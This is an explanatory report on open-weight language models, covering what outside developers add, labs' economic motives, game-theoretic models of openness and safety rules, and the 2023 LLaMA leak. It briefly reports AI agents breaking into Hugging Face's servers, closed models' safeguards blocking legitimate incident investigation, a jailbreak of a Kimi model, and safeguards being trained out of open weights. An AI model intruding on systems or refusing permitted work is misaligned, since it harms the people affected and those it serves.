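# Outside developers who build on published AI models: what they add to a lab's capacity and who should answer for the result

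## What AI labs publish and what outside developers add

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights, which it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and the hardware can run, copy and change the model. Some AI labs keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model's answers. Others post the weights on a public site, usually Hugging Face, for anyone to download. A model released this way is called an open-weight model. The lab that trained and published it is the upstream developer. People outside the lab who modify it, by retraining it, shrinking it or building software around it, are downstream developers. The lab learns some of what they discover.

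### What a lab can release

The most limited access a lab offers is through an API, which lets a customer's program send text to the lab's servers and get text back. Customers can build products on it and sometimes adapt the model, but only within the lab's rules. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) describes how OpenAI let customers train its models further this way while forbidding some kinds of training data and keeping the data on its own servers. The lab can also monitor how customers use the model. Anthropic, whose Claude models run only on systems it oversees, has banned and reported accounts that misused them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

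Once a lab publishes a model's weights, outsiders can run the model without going through the lab. They can use private machines, where the lab sees nothing, and can alter the weights. Weights are of little use without inference code, the program that loads them and computes an answer, so labs normally release the two together. Labs less often release the training code, which contains the procedure and settings that produced the weights, and they release the training data even less often.

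Nobel and colleagues argue that the missing training data matters a great deal. With weights alone, they say, an outsider can tinker with a model but cannot rebuild it or change its architecture (the way its parts connect), so nobody outside Meta could have used Llama 2 to build a rival to Llama 3. They are right about building a rival, but their claim about architecture is too strong. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) lists architectural modifications among the ordinary things people do with released models. When the Beijing lab Moonshot AI built Kimi K3.1 Pro on top of its earlier K3, it replaced some of K3's attention layers, the parts that relate each word to the others. Moonshot had K3's training data and a great deal of computing power, so an outsider would find the same change harder, but not necessarily impossible.

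Withholding training data also prevents some research. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) that outsiders cannot, for example, study how the training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly it represents different populations. He calls open weights "open distribution" and says "open source" requires more.

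The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, similarly requires open-source AI to include the weights, the code, and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it, all under terms that let others study, change and rebuild the system. Very few well-known models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the required information about training data. According to the same report, a Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code for a national model, so full release is possible, but the big labs choose not to do it.

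A lab can also publish frameworks, the software that developers use to train, run or connect models. The best-known example is PyTorch, which Meta led before donating it to the Linux Foundation. A framework works with anyone's models, and a lab can give one away while keeping all its model weights secret.

### The kinds of outside work

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Nobel and colleagues give the toy example of a general model tuned on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics until it writes like him. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that the expense-management company Ramp and the accounting firm EY are tuning Nvidia's models for financial documents. A fine-tuned model is a type of derivative model, a term that also covers models made by merging, compressing or otherwise changing existing ones.

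Developers can merge models without any training. Two developers who fine-tune the same base model produce files of the same shape, so a third can combine them number by number, in the simplest case by averaging. Someone might merge a derivative tuned on Japanese with one tuned on mathematics, hoping to get a model that solves maths problems in Japanese. This sometimes works, but the only way to know is to test the merged model.

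Quantisation stores each of a model's weights at lower precision. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed by three quarters, usually with some loss of accuracy, but the model is still far too large for a home computer. With smaller models, the same technique makes it possible to use a laptop instead of a server.

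Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A firm that wants a cheap way to sort customer complaints can have a large model label a hundred thousand of them, then train a small model on the labels. This doesn't require access to the large model's weights, because the firm can buy its answers through an API if the lab permits this use or doesn't detect it.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working through a task, without changing the model's weights. A language model by itself only produces text, but a coding harness lets it open files, run tests and try again when they fail. According to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo works with Amazon's own coding tool Kiro, and also with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.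 So a user can run one company's model in a competitor's harness, and it is already hard to divide credit or blame for the outcome.

Inference software can also improve without any change to the model. Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights on 4 November 2026, and on the same day Huawei had versions ready to run the model on its Ascend chips, adapted from vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models. IT之家's *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署，2.8 万亿级 MoE 模型能力再进阶* (2026) describes the work, which included new routines for the model's altered attention layers. The adapted software lets people run the model on chips that Moonshot might otherwise have had to support itself.

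Outsiders also test published models. The security firm Mindgard got an earlier Kimi model to drop its safety rules and told Moonshot, but had not heard back when CBS News reported this.

### Who benefits

A published model can serve people whom no lab had assigned anyone to help. Mozilla's report opens with a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and with East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. These examples illustrate open AI in general and do not show that any particular lab's release made the difference. Hugging Face provides a more specific example. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026, its staff tried to investigate with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards classified the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it.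 Hugging Face then used open-weight models to help with the investigation.

The lab benefits less directly. Mark Zuckerberg said of Llama that the more people used it, "the more the flywheel will spin for making Llama better". Linåker and colleagues quote this remark alongside a leaked 2023 Google memo with much the same hope. Outside work could improve a lab's models in only a few ways. The lab can read about an outsider's method and use it to train its next model. It can adopt an outsider's tool or hire its developer. It can also learn from failures that users report through GitHub issues, Hugging Face discussion pages, Discord servers and mailing lists.

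All of these require someone at the lab to notice the work, judge it and redo it at the lab's own scale. Having a reporting channel doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on what comes through it, as Mindgard's unanswered report shows. Much outside work never becomes public, since a company that has tuned a model on its private financial records, for example, has little reason to publish the result. The lab's competitors have the same access as the lab to the work that does become public.

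### Why this is unlike ordinary open-source software

Defenders of open weights often compare them to Linux, the operating system that thousands of outsiders improve together. The comparison holds in some respects, but not for the step that made Linux work.

In open-source software, an outsider who fixes something sends the fix to the project as a "pull request". The maintainers read the changed lines, test them, and merge them into the one version everybody uses. Intel and AMD both contribute this way to the parts of Linux that support their chips, as Nobel and colleagues point out, and every other user gets the improvements free.

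A fine-tuned model can differ from its original in billions of numbers, and no reviewer can read those differences and say what they do. If an outside developer sent Meta a version of Llama that was better at chemistry, Meta could measure the improvement but could not inspect the change to find out what else had shifted. The change also doesn't carry over to a successor with different weights, so the developer has to repeat the work each time. This may explain why, according to earlier research on Hugging Face reported by Linåker and colleagues, developers gather around a new model and then leave for the next one, while software communities tend to stay with one project for years.

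Labs also have trouble getting fixes to the people who use their published models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) observes that a lab which finds a flaw after release can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and people who want to exploit the flaw have good reason to keep the old one. The lab cannot undo the original release. Ordinary software has some of the same problem, though its maintainers can at least identify exactly which lines were wrong.

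This contrast applies only to weights, because frameworks, harnesses and inference programs are ordinary software, and where their code is open, maintainers merge outsiders' changes as usual. A few projects also take outside contributions before training ends. BigScience drew on more than 1,000 contributors to build its BLOOM model, and Marin, a newer effort, runs its model development through pull requests and public code review. In these projects, outsiders help shape what goes into training, and the project then trains the weights.

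### How far published models trail the best ones

In December 2026, "published frontier model" means a model a few months behind the strongest one in existence.

The strongest published weights come from China, where Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all release models. In Europe, Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in the same week that Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. American companies have been returning to publishing weights, first Nvidia and the start-up Reflection, then Meta with Muse Spark Open, and then Amazon with Ergo on 1 December. They had fallen behind. Meta's model scored below three Chinese rivals on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding agents, according to The Indian Express's *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*.

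Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer count based on a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo, the leading American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. These lags grow by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights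 came out.

Three to four months is a fair estimate of the lag in general capability, but the true lag may be longer. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The lag is longer on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026, and the UK government's AI Security Institute found four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Public benchmarks may also make the gap look smaller than it is, since labs can train towards them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it conceded that careless hosting of open models by third parties might inflate the gap on private tests.

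The change in Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fits that suspicion. In October, Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 on its Intelligence Index, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Artificial Analysis then rebuilt the index so that labs could not train on most of it. By 4 December, the gap had grown to 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Stronger closed models had also come out in between, so the new test can't explain the whole increase.

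The gap also depends heavily on the task. Amazon (2026) published results with Ergo in which Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model on one public coding test, DeepSWE. On Amazon's private set of very long tasks, the best open model, Ergo, scored 20.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. Amazon ran those private tests itself, but it had no obvious motive to make its own model look weak next to Anthropic's. The difference is much smaller in casual use. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists K3.1 Pro 24th overall in mid-November's blind user votes on the site Arena, 41 points below the leader. With that gap, voters would prefer the leader about 56 times in 100.

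AISI, the UK institute, describes such a lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before similar cyber abilities become available without the same safeguards. Outside developers could shorten that time if they add enough to a published model.

There are three questions to ask of any evidence about outside developers. The first is whether their changes made the model more capable. Answering it requires comparing the modified model with the original on the same tasks, because a popular derivative may be no more capable than its base. The second is whether the upstream lab gained anything. Showing that requires some sign that the lab's later work used the outsider's method, tool or bug report; a large number of downloads isn't enough. The third is who, at each step from publication to use, could still see what was happening and change or stop it. The lab can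 do all of that for a model behind an API. Once the weights are out, it can refuse to publish the next version, but it cannot take back the copies people already have.

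## Economic theory of why a lab gives its work away

When a lab publishes a model's weights, its competitors can download them too. Economists had studied a similar puzzle in software long before, because firms such as IBM paid programmers to write code that anyone could use for free. They found several ways for a firm to profit from this, some of which work even if no outsider ever improves the product. A lab's decision to publish is therefore weak evidence that it gains much from outside work.

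### How a firm can profit from a free release

Two products are complements when people use them together, like printers and ink, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued that a company should give code away when the extra profit on complementary products exceeds the profit it loses on the code. Computer chips are a complement to language models. If a free model persuades a bank to run its own AI instead of buying answers from OpenAI, the bank needs chips, and Nvidia may well sell them. Nvidia would gain from that sale even if the bank never changed the model.

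Outside improvements matter more when a firm wants its product to become a standard. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year running its models, and an outsider publishes a routine that cuts the cost by 2%. The lab can save about $20 million a year with little effort if the routine is for its own architecture. If it is for a competitor's, the lab's engineers have to adapt it first, and it may not work at all. So a lab wants outsiders to build on its model rather than a competitor's, even though it can read about their methods either way.

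A free release can also help with hiring. Lerner and Tirole thought programmers often worked on open-source projects without pay because future employers could judge their skill from the public code. A lab can likewise use public code built on its models to find people who already know them.

Finally, a release can hurt competitors. A company that sells access to a model will lose customers if something nearly as good is free, while a company that earns its money elsewhere has less to lose. Lerner and Tirole expected a firm to be most tempted to give its work away when it was too small or too far behind to make much from the product.

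Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, studied inventors who give up their exclusive rights and let anyone see how an invention works, a practice he called free revealing. *Democratizing Innovation* (2005) distinguishes users, who benefit from using an invention, from manufacturers, who benefit from selling it. A user often loses little by revealing an invention, especially if competitors would soon have found something similar. One of von Hippel's examples, from the historian Robert Allen, is the ironmakers of nineteenth-century Cleveland, in the north of England, who told each other the heights and temperatures of their new furnaces. Each firm built on what the others had tried, and over time the furnaces grew taller and hotter and burned less fuel.

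In von Hippel's terms, Meta has mostly been a user of language models, since it puts them into apps that earn money from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly manufacturers. The ironmakers are a better comparison for published weights than Linux is, because they learned what had worked and built it again themselves instead of merging their furnaces into one. A lab has to do the same with an outsider's training method.

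### The reasons Meta gave

Meta has explained its reasons at length, mostly to investors. In April 2023, when Meta had released its first LLaMA model only to researchers, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked Mark Zuckerberg about open systems. According to Rev's *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), he answered that Meta, unlike some competitors, did not sell cloud computing and so had no need to keep its infrastructure software private. He said Meta would be better off if the industry standardised on the tools it used, because it could then benefit from other people's improvements. He did not extend this argument to the code for Meta's main products, which the company had never published. According to the technology strategy newsletter Stratechery, Meta saw an opportunity in open source but was not yet sure how to take advantage of it.

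On the next quarter's call, Meta (2023) announced that it was releasing Llama 2 for commercial use as well as research. It described the release as part of its long history of open-sourcing infrastructure and AI work, citing PyTorch as an example.

On 1 February 2024, Zuckerberg gave his fullest account of how Meta benefits from giving away expensive research (Meta, 2024). His short answer was that "open sourcing improves our models". He also said that community feedback and scrutiny make open software safer and cheaper to run, that an industry standard makes it easier to bring new developments into Meta's products, and that researchers like to work on open systems, which helps Meta hire them. He thought Meta would lose little, because other open models would be available anyway and its own data and product features would still set its apps apart.

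On the July 2024 call, just after the release of Llama 3.1, he put more weight on the standard. He described models as "ecosystems", according to Meta (2024), and said Meta could not develop all the tools, efficiency improvements and chip optimisations itself, so it needed developers across the industry to use Llama so that they would build these things around it. As evidence that the approach worked, he said Meta had saved billions of dollars through the Open Compute Project, which shares designs for data-centre hardware, because suppliers had standardised on Meta's designs. He also said Meta had benefited from the industry's contributions to PyTorch and React, a toolkit for building web pages.

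These examples support Zuckerberg's argument less than he wanted. PyTorch and React are ordinary software, and Open Compute saved money because suppliers built to a common design. None of this is much like improving a model's weights. In his opening remarks on the two 2024 calls, Zuckerberg gave no figure for Meta's gains from outside work on Llama and named no outside change that Meta had put into a Llama model. The "efficiency improvements" and "silicon optimizations" he hoped for are mostly improvements to the software around a model, and his examples fit that kind of work best.

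He told investors in February 2024 that Meta would also improve its AI by learning from how hundreds of millions of people used it in Meta's apps. He considered this even more important than the data used at the start of training. Meta gets no such data when an outsider runs Llama on a private machine.

Zuckerberg also wanted to avoid depending on another company for AI as Meta depends on Apple, whose rules it must follow to put its apps on iPhones. In the open letter he published with Llama 3.1, he had Apple in mind when he complained about competitors that tax developers, impose arbitrary rules and block new products (quoted in Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay*). This is a stronger reason for Meta to train its own model than to publish it, since a private Llama would also have freed Meta from depending on OpenAI.

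Critics suspected a simpler motive. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported their view that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field by giving away a powerful model. Lerner and Tirole would have expected much the same of a company in Meta's position. The critics' explanation is also compatible with everything Zuckerberg said, because a free model can both weaken OpenAI and attract outside developers.

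### Meta closes its best model, then reopens

Zuckerberg argued in his letter that publishing Llama did not reduce Meta's revenue because Meta did not sell access to models. By 2025 he sounded less committed to openness. The news report *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* interpreted his words to mean that open release might no longer be the default for Meta's most advanced work. It also noted that closed models give a company more control over how it makes money from them.

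In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark and kept the weights private. In August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Meta also said it would open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, which was available only through Meta's own products or API. Meta later published a model called Muse Spark Open.

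The reasons for the August announcement had changed too. In the essay that Fortune describes, Zuckerberg argued that a few companies should not control powerful AI, and that America needed open models good enough to compete with those from DeepSeek and Moonshot. He asked Washington to remove hurdles for American developers instead of restricting foreign models. These arguments are about competition and politics, and a company can believe all of them without expecting outsiders to improve its next model.

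Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark's weights private suggests that it didn't consider outside work on them essential. It probably expected to gain more from keeping the model to itself than from releasing it, at least for a while. The decision doesn't show how large either benefit was, and it could have had several causes, since Meta had also changed its AI leadership and its models. Meta could still read outside research on Llama and on Chinese models, so it lost only the new work that outsiders would have built on Muse Spark.

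Chinese releases may have changed Meta's incentives again. When competitors already give away strong models, keeping a slightly weaker one private protects less revenue, and outside developers will build their tools around the competitors' models if Meta offers them nothing. Publishing also helps competitors less, because they can already get something as good elsewhere. So publishing Muse Spark makes more sense now, even if Meta values outside improvements no more than it did in April.

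PyTorch stayed open throughout. Releasing a framework exposes much less of what Meta spends its money on than releasing weights does, and Meta can absorb outsiders' improvements to a framework much more easily.

### Unpaid work and control

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that calling AI "open" hides how much power stays with a few large companies. Anyone may download a model, but only a few firms have the data and computing power to train the next one. Those firms can also shape how everyone else works by giving away the frameworks that developers learn to use. Outsiders then find bugs, write tools and test new uses without pay, and the large firms can put the results into their products.

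The critics are right that Meta keeps control of its models. Llama's users had no vote when Meta kept Muse Spark private, though many had built their work around Meta's models. Meta also restricts what people may do with the models it does publish. In 2023 the Open Source Initiative objected that Llama 2 was not open source because of these restrictions, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*. The criticism applies less well to PyTorch, because Meta gave it to the Linux Foundation.

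The complaint about unpaid labour is harder to assess, because outside developers benefit too. A student who downloads a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and spends a weekend making it run faster on a laptop, may gain at least as much from the exchange as Meta does. The student can keep using the model whatever Meta does next, and can show the work to an employer.

Many outside developers are also paid by their employers to do this work. Huawei paid its engineers to adapt inference software for Kimi K3.1 Pro because it wanted to sell chips. Ramp and EY pay people to tune Nvidia's models to process their own financial documents. Moonshot and Nvidia may benefit from this work without paying for it, but the people doing it aren't unpaid volunteers. These examples don't show what share of outside work is paid, and the critics' description better fits hobbyists who spend evenings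 compressing models or answering questions on Discord.

Outsiders can gain from the exchange without controlling it. Higher pay for the people who improve Llama wouldn't give them a say in whether Meta publishes Llama's successor, and an unpaid volunteer's bug report remains just as useful to the volunteer when Meta uses it too.

### A formal model of how open to be

The arguments so far leave out how a lab's choice affects the effort of the people who build on its model. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a game between two firms. The upstream firm has a finished general-purpose model, which the downstream firm can fine-tune for a specialised market. A regulator has already announced how open a model must be to count as open source and the penalty for one that is less open. The penalty represents legal duties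 that open-source models are exempt from, as under the EU AI Act.

The firms then act in this order:

1. They bargain over how to share revenue.
2. The upstream firm chooses an openness level between 0 and 1. A model close to 0 is available only on the firm's terms, and at 1 everything is public and free of restrictions.
3. The downstream firm decides whether to use the model and, if so, how much to improve it.

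Let q be the quality of the original model and Q its quality after fine-tuning. Revenue equals Q. Let w be openness, s the upstream firm's negotiated share of revenue, h the cost of running the model per unit of quality, and e the upstream firm's reputational reward for openness. The payoffs are:

- Upstream: [e × w + s × (1 − w)] × Q − q × w − h × (1 − w) × Q, minus the penalty if w is below the threshold.
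- Downstream: [1 − s × (1 − w)] × Q − (Q − q)² ÷ w − h × w × Q.

As the upstream firm opens its model, it can no longer charge everyone for access, so it collects less of its negotiated share but gains reputation. It pays to document and release the model but saves on running costs because users run their own copies. The downstream firm keeps more revenue and can fine-tune the model at lower cost, though it now pays for the computers.

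Game theorists solve such a game from the last move backwards. The downstream firm improves the model until a further improvement would cost more than it earns, which gives:

Q − q = ½ × w × [1 − s × (1 − w) − h × w]

Suppose the firms share revenue equally and running costs are 0.1. The downstream firm then adds 0.058 to the model's quality at an openness of 0.2, and 0.45 at full openness. So openness brings in much more outside work, as Zuckerberg hoped.

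But the outside contribution cannot exceed 0.5 in this game, however good the original model is. An addition of 0.45 would raise a model's quality from 0.1 to 0.55, but would improve a model of quality 5 by only 9%. Meanwhile, the upstream firm's lost revenue and release costs keep growing with the quality of its model. Qiu and colleagues therefore find that firms tend to keep their stronger models closed.

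A penalty can change that decision, but only if it is large enough. The upstream firm breaks even between staying closed and just meeting the threshold when:

penalty = threshold × (s × Q + q − e × Q − h × Q)

The terms in brackets are the revenue share the firm gives up and the cost of release, minus the reputation it gains and the running costs it saves. If the penalty is below this amount, the firm pays it and keeps its model closed, so the penalty is a loss with no gain in openness. If the threshold and penalty are both too high, the firm withdraws its model.

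When the firm does comply, the effect depends on the quality of the original model. If the model is weak (quality 0.1 in the paper's example), some rules make both firms better off, because the downstream firm improves the model enough to compensate the upstream firm for opening it. If the model is stronger (quality 1), a higher threshold still leads to more fine-tuning but moves money from the upstream firm to the downstream firm.

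The game's result about strong models assumes that an improvement of a given size costs the downstream firm the same whether it starts from a weak model or a strong one. If a good coding harness added more to a strong model than to a weak one, the upstream firm could have more reason to open the strong one. The paper points out that closed models have led open ones by several months, as its theory predicts. One would also expect this pattern if companies that were behind published their models to hurt the leaders, a motive the game leaves out because it has only one upstream firm.

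The game also ends after one round of fine-tuning, so the upstream firm never studies the downstream firm's work and uses it to train a successor, which is the benefit Zuckerberg claimed for Llama. The value of reputation is assumed, so the game can't be used to estimate what outside work is worth to a lab. Competition among downstream firms could also make that work less valuable. In an earlier model by Xu and others, which Qiu and colleagues summarise, the first firms to fine-tune a partly open model do less of it to keep an advantage over later ones, and everyone can end up worse off than with a closed model.

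### A formal model of who makes the product safe

Control matters more in the second game, where both firms can spend money on safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak safety rule that applies only to downstream firms can make the final product less safe. This result bears on who should answer for modified models.

The regulator moves first and can set a minimum safety level, or floor, for either firm or both. The firms then agree on how to share revenue. Next, the upstream firm builds a model with some level of safety, and the downstream firm can add more before selling the product. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing.

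In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final safety level, because customers pay more for a safer product. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they share revenue equally, with a as the upstream firm's contribution and b as the final level, the payoffs are:

- Upstream: ½ × b − a²
- Downstream: ½ × b − (b − a)²

Without a rule, the downstream firm does best by adding 0.25 of safety, because any more would cost it more than its half-share of the extra revenue. The upstream firm knows this and also contributes 0.25, for the same reason. The product's safety is 0.50, and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

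Now the regulator requires the downstream firm to reach at least 0.40, which is below the product's current safety level of 0.50. The upstream firm can now contribute nothing and leave the downstream firm to meet the rule alone. The downstream firm spends 0.16 to reach 0.40 and receives 0.20 in revenue. It keeps 0.04, which is better than walking away. The upstream firm also receives 0.20 and spends nothing. This is more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it stops contributing and the rule lowers safety to 0.40.

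The same formulas give different results when the regulator changes the floor or the firm it applies to:

| Rule | Upstream contribution | Final safety | Upstream payoff | Downstream payoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Downstream floor of 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Downstream floor of 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Upstream floor of 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
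| Upstream floor of 0.50 and downstream floor of 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, a downstream rule makes the product less safe than having no rule only if the floor is above 0.375 and below 0.50. If the floor is lower, the upstream firm doesn't cut its contribution, because it would lose too much revenue. A floor above 0.50 makes the product safer, though the upstream firm then takes all the profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor will reduce safety however the firms share revenue, as long as each gets a part. When the floor is just below the unregulated level of safety, the upstream firm loses almost no revenue by letting safety fall to the floor, and it saves much or all of what it was spending.

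The equal split keeps the arithmetic simple, but in the paper the firms bargain over the split after they learn the rule. In the paper's example, with a downstream floor of 0.49, the split that maximises the firms' combined payoff gives the upstream firm about 88% of revenue. Safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49, but the upstream firm's payoff rises from 0.1875 to about 0.37 and the downstream firm's payoff is zero.

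The last row of the table shows that rules for both firms can leave both better off. The firms could not achieve this by promising each other to spend more. If the upstream firm contributed 0.50 first, the downstream firm would do better to stop at 0.75 than to go on to 1.00 as promised, and the upstream firm would earn only 0.125. Knowing this, the upstream firm would contribute less in the first place. A binding rule solves the problem because the downstream firm can no longer break its promise.

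Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation. A less flattering explanation also fits their game, in which the upstream firm earns more under either downstream rule in the table than with no rule. A lab that asked lawmakers to regulate only the businesses using its models might want someone else to pay for safety.

The paper also studies products with both safety and performance. Computer solutions to 49,686 versions of that game again showed that weak downstream rules could backfire. All the versions used the same simple costs, with different floors and revenue shares, so the large number doesn't make the result more realistic. Neither this paper nor the one by Qiu and colleagues estimated either firm's costs from real companies. The numbers show how the incentives could work, but a regulator can't use them to decide where to set a floor.

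For open-weight models, the game's most doubtful assumption is that the downstream firm can only add safety. A developer who has the weights can also remove a model's safeguards by training it further. The upstream firm's effort may then achieve less than in the game, and a rule requiring the downstream firm to preserve those safeguards could be more useful. The game also assumes that the downstream firm can make up for anything the upstream firm leaves undone, but the downstream firm may be unable to fix a problem that comes from training data it has never seen.

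The proof also requires the upstream firm to receive part of the revenue. A lab that gives its weights away and gets nothing from the businesses that use them would spend nothing on safety in this game even without a rule, so a downstream rule could not make it spend less. Real labs do test and train their free models for safety, perhaps because they care about their reputation or about harm to the public. The result could still apply to them if a downstream safety rule made them worry less about either.

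## Case histories of what outsiders built and what labs took back

Labs sometimes learn from the outsiders who build on their models, and occasionally they say so in print. The clearest case is a method for getting models to read longer texts, which outside developers worked out on Meta's models and DeepSeek and OpenAI later used in theirs. Qiu and colleagues' game doesn't capture this kind of learning, because it ends before the upstream firm can learn anything from the people who build on its model.

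### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta published the code but gave the weights only to researchers who applied. Within about a week someone leaked the weights, and anybody could download them. Meta had not trained LLaMA to follow instructions or hold a conversation, so those abilities were among the first things outsiders tried to add.

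The best-known account of what outside developers did comes from a competitor. Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google, posted a memo on an internal system in early April, and colleagues shared it thousands of times, according to Love, Metz and Alba (2023), in *‘We have no secret sauce’*. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, though they said they disagreed with it.

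According to Sernau's timeline, Artem Andreenko got LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer, on 12 March, though too slowly to be of use. A day later Stanford released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that followed instructions, and the developer Eric Wang wrote code that could do the same training within hours on one gaming graphics card. On 18 March Georgi Gerganov used 4-bit quantisation to run LLaMA at a practical speed on a MacBook's ordinary processor. By the end of the month a group from several universities had released Vicuna, a chatbot that cost about $300 to train.

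Wang's code relied on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a method from 2021. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, whereas LoRA keeps the weights fixed and trains a small add-on for some of the large tables that hold them. One such table in the smallest LLaMA has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can describe a change to the whole table as the product of two much smaller tables, say 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers. The developer trains and stores 1/256 as many numbers but has a narrower range of possible changes.

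Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, describes a chart of GPT-4's grades for several chatbots' answers, with ChatGPT set at 100%. The 13-billion-weight LLaMA scored 68%, Alpaca 76%, Vicuna 92% and Google's own Bard 93%. Even Sernau called this way of grading suspect. When Berkeley researchers asked people to compare their $100 model, Koala, with ChatGPT, people preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time, but that figure counts every tie in Koala's favour.

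The outsiders also benefited from OpenAI's work, without its cooperation. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted on the site ShareGPT, so part of its improvement came from copying a model that had cost far more to train. It's fair to say that outsiders turned LLaMA into a usable chatbot within weeks and for very little money, but much less clear that they had matched ChatGPT.

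Sernau thought Meta was the one clear winner. He wrote that it had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor", because most of the new work used its architecture and nothing stopped Meta from putting that work into its products. He gave no example of Meta doing so, but he was writing only a month after the leak. Google could also read the same public code.

Meta had little control by then. Its licence prohibited commercial use, but Sernau considered it impractical to prosecute individuals. He also pointed out that people could share LoRA add-ons separately from Meta's weights, which in his view put the add-ons outside Meta's licence. Anyone using an add-on still needed a copy of LLaMA, but copies were easy to find after the leak.

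### Where the memo went wrong

Sernau expected open models to eclipse OpenAI's unless OpenAI changed its stance, and he told Google not to expect to catch up with open source. More than three and a half years later, the best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by three or four months. OpenAI published two open-weight models in 2025 but kept its strongest ones closed.

He was also wrong to argue that giant models were slowing Google down and that it should pay more attention to models with fewer than 20 billion weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model of late 2026, has more than 200 times as many weights as Vicuna. Google did the opposite of what he advised and merged its two main AI groups. Demis Hassabis, who runs the combined Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that even Google didn't have enough computing power for two frontier projects.

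Sernau's most interesting mistake concerned fine-tuning. Since developers can add one LoRA on top of another, he expected improvements to accumulate on the same model until training a new one from scratch, and losing them all, was no longer worthwhile. This would have made a published model much more like Linux. Instead, labs kept training new models and developers moved on to them. Add-ons for LLaMA would have had to be very good to make up for several years of better data and more computing power.

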